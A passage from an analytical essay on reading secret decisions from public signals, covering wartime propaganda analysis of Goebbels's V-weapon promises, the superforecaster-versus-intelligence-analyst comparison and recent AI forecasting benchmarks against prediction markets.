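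The American analysts worked for the Foreign Broadcast Intelligence Service, part of the Federal Communications Commission. They read transcripts of German radio and press reports and tried to work out what the leaders in Berlin expected and intended. One of them, Alexander George, later compared their inferences with captured German documents. In *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1956) and a book published three years later, he tried to reconstruct how the successful inferences worked.

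In George's model, leaders assess their situation, form expectations and choose a policy. The propaganda ministry then picks an aim that serves the policy and techniques that serve the aim, and someone writes the broadcast. An analyst works backwards from the broadcast, asking why the ministry would want listeners to hear it now, and then what the leaders would have to expect for that aim to make sense.

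The best example in his book came from British analysts, who did better on this subject than the Americans. In 1943 German propaganda promised retaliation for Allied bombing and hinted at a new weapon. On their own, these statements were weak evidence that the weapon existed, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. According to a wartime British paper held by History Commons, Germany had talked of a "secret weapon" throughout the war, so more such talk was "not by itself significant".

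The British analysts assumed that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, wouldn't deliberately mislead the German people about a gain in German strength, according to the CIA's *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, a review of the book. They therefore concluded from his promise of retaliation that some new weapon existed. To estimate when the retaliation would begin, they reasoned that he would be careful not to promise it too far ahead, because Germans would lose faith in him if nothing came. They thought he would allow himself three months at most, so a promise in early November would mean that the leaders expected to begin by early February.

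The weapon was real, but the first V-1 flying bombs fell on London on 12 June 1944, according to the German Propaganda Archive's *First Results of the V-1*, more than three months after the last promise of 1943. The analysts had inferred what the leaders expected, but the leaders were too optimistic about their own weapon. Someone who had used the inference to buy a contract on an attack by the end of March would have lost money despite reading Goebbels correctly.

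The Allies already knew about the rocket projects, according to GHDI, a collection of German historical documents, so the case isn't a pure test of reading propaganda. Still, the analysts did better than most of the public, who had only the threats to go on. TIME's *World Battlefronts One Fell Stroke* reported a British poll in which 59% thought the Germans were bluffing about their secret weapon. Most of those people presumably judged the claim by how honest the Nazis generally were, while the analysts considered which particular lies would do Goebbels too much harm.

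### Right 81% of the time

According to the CIA memo, George concluded that 81% of the American analysts' inferences were accurate. This is probably the best test of reading between the lines, because the analysts committed to their inferences before they could know the answers. But the figure needs several qualifications.

It covers only inferences that George could check. His main source was Goebbels's diary. *Goebbels' Principles of Propaganda* describes what survived of it in Berlin as close to 6,800 pages, averaging fewer than 100 words each, with many gaps between January 1942 and December 1943. George couldn't judge an inference right or wrong if no surviving document mentioned its subject. He was also judging the work of his own former office.

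Above all, the 81% figure means little unless we know how hard the questions were, just as a bettor's win rate means little without the prices of the bets. For example, an analyst who inferred every week that the Germans didn't expect an invasion that week would have had an excellent record.

Propaganda analysis has also failed. According to the CIA review, nobody had told the American analysts to look for German concern about North Africa before the Allied landings there in 1942, so they kept searching for signs that Germany expected an attack across the English Channel or in northern Europe. The British had better instructions and did better. George also recognised that leaders who want surprise may skip the propaganda that would normally prepare the public, leaving analysts without the evidence they rely on.

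Analysts continued the work after the war. Chinese troops had entered North Korea by November 1950, and other intelligence reports put their number at 18,000 "volunteers". The analysts inferred from China's very unusual propaganda campaign that there were at least 100,000, and Terrazas calls their estimates fairly accurate. But one CIA office thought analysts should only describe the direction of propaganda, because any further conclusion was "dangerous" and "hazardous".

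The analysts' main tool was a large file of past statements. In 1971 China issued its 496th "serious warning" about American aircraft in its airspace. None of the previous 495 had led to retaliation, so the chance of retaliation this time was probably well below 1%. In December 1978 analysts checked China's warnings to Vietnam against the same kind of file and found threats China hadn't used since it invaded India in 1962. Two months later Chinese troops entered Vietnam. A newspaper reader without such a file might have found the 1971 warning just as alarming as the 1978 threats.

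These methods assume that leaders control what the media print. The CIA memo dates from 1988, when the Soviet Union was allowing more open debate, and its author worried that unusual articles were becoming too common to signal a change of policy. The problem is worse in a free press, where an odd sentence may come from a source, a reporter or a hurried editor. The methods therefore work best on official statements by organisations with consistent habits, such as central banks and foreign ministries.

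### Reading too much into a story

A reader who looks for enough clues will nearly always find one. Suppose there are ten clues, and each appears independently in 10% of ordinary stories and 30% of stories with a secret decision behind them. Each clue alone has a likelihood ratio of 3. But at least one of the ten will appear in 65% of ordinary stories and 97% of the others, so finding at least one has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. If the chance of a secret decision was 10% beforehand, finding at least one clue raises it to 14%, while finding a single clue chosen in advance would raise it to 25%.

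Clues are even easier to find after the event. Once Chinese troops had entered Vietnam, the phrases from 1962 looked like an obvious warning. The CIA memo says it was "not rash" to anticipate the attack, but that doesn't show that anyone predicted it. One precedent is also very weak evidence. The file would be more convincing if it recorded how many other unusual phrases had appeared over those 16 years without a war following. Readers can protect themselves by writing down their two probabilities before they know the outcome and by keeping a record of the failures.

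One reader of *How to Bounded Distrust* proposed a test of its rules. Mowshowitz and a group of volunteers would use them to interpret articles on unfamiliar subjects, and their written interpretations would then be checked against the facts. Later, new volunteers would try either the original rules or a revised list. Another reader tried the rules on a Reuters report about the storming of government buildings in Brazil in January 2023. The report didn't mention anyone inside being afraid or hurt, so the reader inferred from the rules that the buildings had been empty. An article in Vox confirmed that Congress was in recess and its building mostly empty. But the rules also led to another interpretation, which the same reader thought would sound like a wild conspiracy theory. One success on one article is very little evidence that the rules work.

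Planted stories are harder to guard against, because whoever plants one can supply several clues at once. In the sanctions example, suppose the story includes a confidential detail of a kind found in 60% of true stories and 20% of false ones, and the ministry doesn't issue its usual denial. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of 10, 3 and 7 gives 210, which would make a decision 96% likely.

That calculation assumes that the clues coincide only by chance when there is no decision. Suppose instead that a government that hasn't decided anything plants such a story on 1% of days, with a convincing detail and a well-timed silence, perhaps to frighten the bank. The three clues then appear together about 1.06% of the time without a decision, compared with 12.6% of the time with one. This small chance of deliberate deception lowers the estimate from 96% to 57%, a larger effect than that of all the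 ordinary uncertainty about reporters and their sources.

The danger grows if sources know how people read them. *On Bounded Distrust* calls the skill of reading them "anti-inductive", meaning that a pattern becomes less reliable as people come to rely on it. If traders buy whenever the ministry fails to deny a report, an official can move the price by saying nothing. The CIA memo, however, argues that propaganda tends to reveal policy even when its writers know foreign analysts are reading. It cites the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory that people try to keep their words consistent with their actions. This tendency may be part of the reason, but it wouldn't stop someone who set out to deceive.

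How much a source risks by making a claim is probably a better guide. Goebbels could have promised retaliation years in advance to frighten the British, but millions of Germans would have expected him to deliver it. An official who tells a reporter that the government is "considering" a strike risks very little, because if no strike comes, nobody can show that the government didn't consider it.

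## Can forecasters who use only public sources match those with secrets?

Between 2011 and 2015 the US government ran a forecasting tournament in which amateurs worked from public sources, as the wartime analysts who monitored German radio had. According to a widely repeated claim, the best of these amateurs, called superforecasters, beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read classified information. If that is right, most secrets are worth much less than the Maduro bets suggest.

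### Where the 30% came from

David Ignatius made the claim public on 1 November 2013 in *More Chatter Than Needed*, a *Washington Post* column about the National Security Agency's mass collection of phone calls and messages. Citing a participant in the project, he wrote that its top forecasters "performed about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts".

The forecasters belonged to the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock (not the Tetlock who studied stale news). The project was one of five teams in the tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a government research agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events, and each season the project put the most accurate 2% into teams of superforecasters. The analysts traded on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal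 exchange on a classified network. They bet points instead of money, and several hundred of them traded regularly.

People who repeat the claim usually cite an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and three co-authors. They compared the project with the analysts' market on 139 questions from the 2013–14 season and got a number similar to Ignatius's 30%. But Ignatius can't have seen those results. Fewer than 20% of the questions had closed when his column appeared, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, executives at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. They wonder whether he saw the previous season's figures, but they don't know. His 30% therefore has no published data behind it.

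### An error of 0.15 against 0.23

Goldstein and his co-authors used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and the outcome. On a yes-or-no question, the project's version runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for one that was certain and wrong. A forecast of 80% scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. The group averaged the daily scores for each question, then averaged across questions.

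The analysts' market had an error score of 0.23, and the project's best method scored 0.15, which is 34.7% lower when calculated from the unrounded scores. A forecaster who always gave the right answer a 66% chance would score about 0.23, and one who always gave it a 73% chance would score about 0.15.

The project reached 0.15 with a formula called All Surveys Logit. The formula combined recent forecasts from selected volunteers, giving more weight to volunteers with good records, relevant expertise and promising psychological test results. It then moved the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, so 70% might become 84%. This adjustment makes sense if each person is too cautious because they know only part of the evidence.

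Most of the volunteers in this pool were not superforecasters, and nobody compared superforecasters alone with the analysts. Yet in *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), project researchers Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues repeat the claim that elite forecasters were more accurate than analysts with classified information, citing Goldstein's paper as evidence.

### Market against market

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the consultancy Arb Research, raises a larger objection. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers clearly beat the analysts only when a formula combined the volunteers' forecasts, and nobody tried that formula on the analysts' forecasts. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably less accurate than the analysts' prediction market, and the volunteers' own prediction market was about as accurate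 as the analysts'. Misha Yagudin, one of the reviewers, thinks the formula would probably have improved the analysts' forecasts dramatically, because few people seem to have traded in their market.

The scoring may have helped the project too. Goldstein's group picked All Surveys Logit from about twenty methods after seeing the results, although they replied that several others came within 2% of it. Every question also counted equally, however long it stayed open, so forecasters could improve their expected score by overstating the chance of events that would close a question early. The project rewarded its volunteers by this measure, while both markets used Hanson's logarithmic rule, which doesn't create that incentive.

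Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler answer with evidence from the following season, when the project opened a market only for superforecasters. They report no statistically significant difference in accuracy between that market and All Surveys Logit, which had beaten the analysts' market a year earlier. This suggests that a market of superforecasters would have beaten the analysts too. But the argument combines results from two seasons with different questions, and it compares a hand-picked 2% of volunteers with any analyst who chose to trade. A market of the analysts with the best records would have been a fairer comparison.

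Results from that same season support part of their answer. Atanasov and colleagues found that markets and pooled forecasts were statistically tied, while small groups of elite forecasters beat crowds three times their size under both systems. Choosing good forecasters seems to matter more than choosing between a market and pooled forecasts. All Surveys Logit partly favored good forecasters by weighting people by their records, while the analysts' market could do so only through the size of their bets.

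Other differences between the two groups make it even harder to isolate the value of secrets. Tim Oliver, a reader of the review, points out that the project gave its volunteers $150 gift cards for a year's work. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on government forecasting, suspects that some analysts traded outside their specialty, perhaps as a break from it. He also cites experiments in which people gave information more weight because it was secret. Analysts who do this could forecast worse with secret information than without it.

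### Intelligence reports against the market

Analysts don't seem to use secrets better in their ordinary reports than in a game played for points. In a test published in 2018, Stastny and Lehner took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and posted them as questions on the analysts' market. Because the reports used phrases such as "we cannot rule out", five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 11.4 percentage points closer to the truth than those estimates.

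The market had newer information, because the questions opened between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. But its lead was smaller for older reports, and the market still led when the readers adjusted their estimates for later events. Both sides had access to classified information, so the study compares two ways of using secrets rather than secrets with public news.

In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) found a more basic problem in the same data. The readers had also given their own opinions before and after reading each report.

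| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Analysts' market | 0.188 |
| Reader's own opinion before reading | 0.194 |
| Report, as the reader understood it | 0.252 |
| Report, adjusted for later events | 0.238 |
| Reader's own opinion after reading | 0.150 |

On this scale of 0 to 1, always answering 50% would score 0.25. The probabilities readers took from the reports scored no better than that. When the same readers made forecasts alone, without the reports, they were about as accurate as the whole market.

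Mandel doubts that specialists' reports were really worse than a non-specialist's first guess. He thinks the readers, who had just written down their own opinions, let these influence their estimates of what the reports meant. Readers whose own forecasts scored badly also tended to infer forecasts from the reports that scored badly, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers. This is weaker evidence for his explanation than it seems, because the readers answered different questions, and a reader with hard questions would tend to score badly on both.

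The readers' average score of 0.150 suggests that reading the reports helped, but the figure looks doubtful. The standard deviation is 0.355, almost the largest possible with that average, and would require nearly every reader to have answered 0% or 100% nearly every time. Without that figure, the study contains little evidence about how much the reports' secrets helped forecasters.

### Why secrets made so little difference

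Access to secrets therefore gave no visible advantage on the tournament's questions, probably partly because many of them concerned slow developments that anyone could follow. Society of Actuaries (2015) quotes two questions from the season after the one Goldstein studied. One was whether Scotland would vote for independence, which secret intelligence could not settle. The other was when Iran would release Jason Rezaian, a Washington Post reporter held in Tehran. A few Iranian officials controlled that decision, so a spy among them would have had an advantage.

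Rare secrets also barely change average scores. Suppose the analysts knew of a decision from the day a question opened and gave the correct answer a 90% chance, while public forecasters gave it 20%. The analysts' error would be 0.02 and the public's 1.28. One such question among 139 would improve the analysts' average, relative to the public's, by only 0.009, so it would take about nine to cover the gap between 0.23 and 0.15. If the analysts learned each secret only in the last tenth of the time a question was open, it would take almost 90.

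The tie between the two markets therefore suggests that analysts seldom held a decisive secret for long, unless the volunteers made up for it by forecasting better. The tie is very weak evidence about a commando raid, which most analysts with a security clearance wouldn't have known about. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment admits in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* that the company's forecasts add little when political decisions rest on classified data.

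The limits of public sources are clearest when the secret is the date of an event. Fan and colleagues grouped Polymarket contracts that asked about the same event with different deadlines, so they could separate the information in prices about whether an event would happen from the information about when. Only about one-eighth of it concerned timing. A week before the attack on Iran, 18 contracts that would pay out because of it were open, but only the eight with deadlines at the end of March or later cost more than 50 cents.

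### AI forecasters that read the news

AI systems can read far more public news than any volunteer, and they now forecast about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' scores on the institute's test were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had last taken the test in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

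A newer contest avoids this problem by having people and machines answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had led by 20 points.

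Researchers can also test AI systems on past events, which is quicker, but later information leaks in easily. A model may have learned the outcome during training, and telling it to pretend it doesn't know works poorly. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus, cites a study in which this left a 52% gap in Brier scores. Search engines cause further leaks by putting the wrong date on pages. The developers of AIA Forecaster, one such system, found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. At that rate, a system that reads 30 results per question would meet at least one leak on about 39% of questions if the leaks were spread at random.

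Some researchers respond by using only models and documents that predate the forecast. It is safer to ask about events that haven't happened yet, as ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests do. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that this removes any risk that a model saw the answer in training. It also slows testing, and new ForecastBench entries wait 50 days before they appear on the main leaderboard.

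### Matching the price, or copying it

Market prices are harder to beat than most people's forecasts, and the best AI systems now roughly match them. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, published in October 2026, compares AI agents with Polymarket on 54 questions, using market prices from about a minute before the agents' forecast cutoff. With the fullest access to information, six models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it, on an index where higher is better. Without any search, every model did worse than the market, by as much as 10.8 points, so much of the agents' accuracy evidently comes from research rather than from what they already know. With only 54 questions, luck could explain a lead of two or three points.

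Some systems may do well just by repeating the market price. On questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench shows entrants the price from ten days before the forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) reanalysed 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was clearly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters and a system from the company Cassi came closest.

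That comparison is slightly unfair to the entrants, because Dominus used the price on the day the forecast was due, which was more accurate than the older price they saw. But even copying the older price would have matched or beaten 75% of the entries on the leaderboard. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which don't search the news, scored 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by submitting it unchanged. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, but it uses the same benchmark, so it is not independent support.

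An AI system that copies the market price benefits from inside information only if insiders' trades have already moved the price. Dominus mentions a Financial Times test in which AI matched the market on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, which traders can usually predict from public information. On the evening before Maduro's capture, a forecast that matched the market's would have given his removal that month a low probability.
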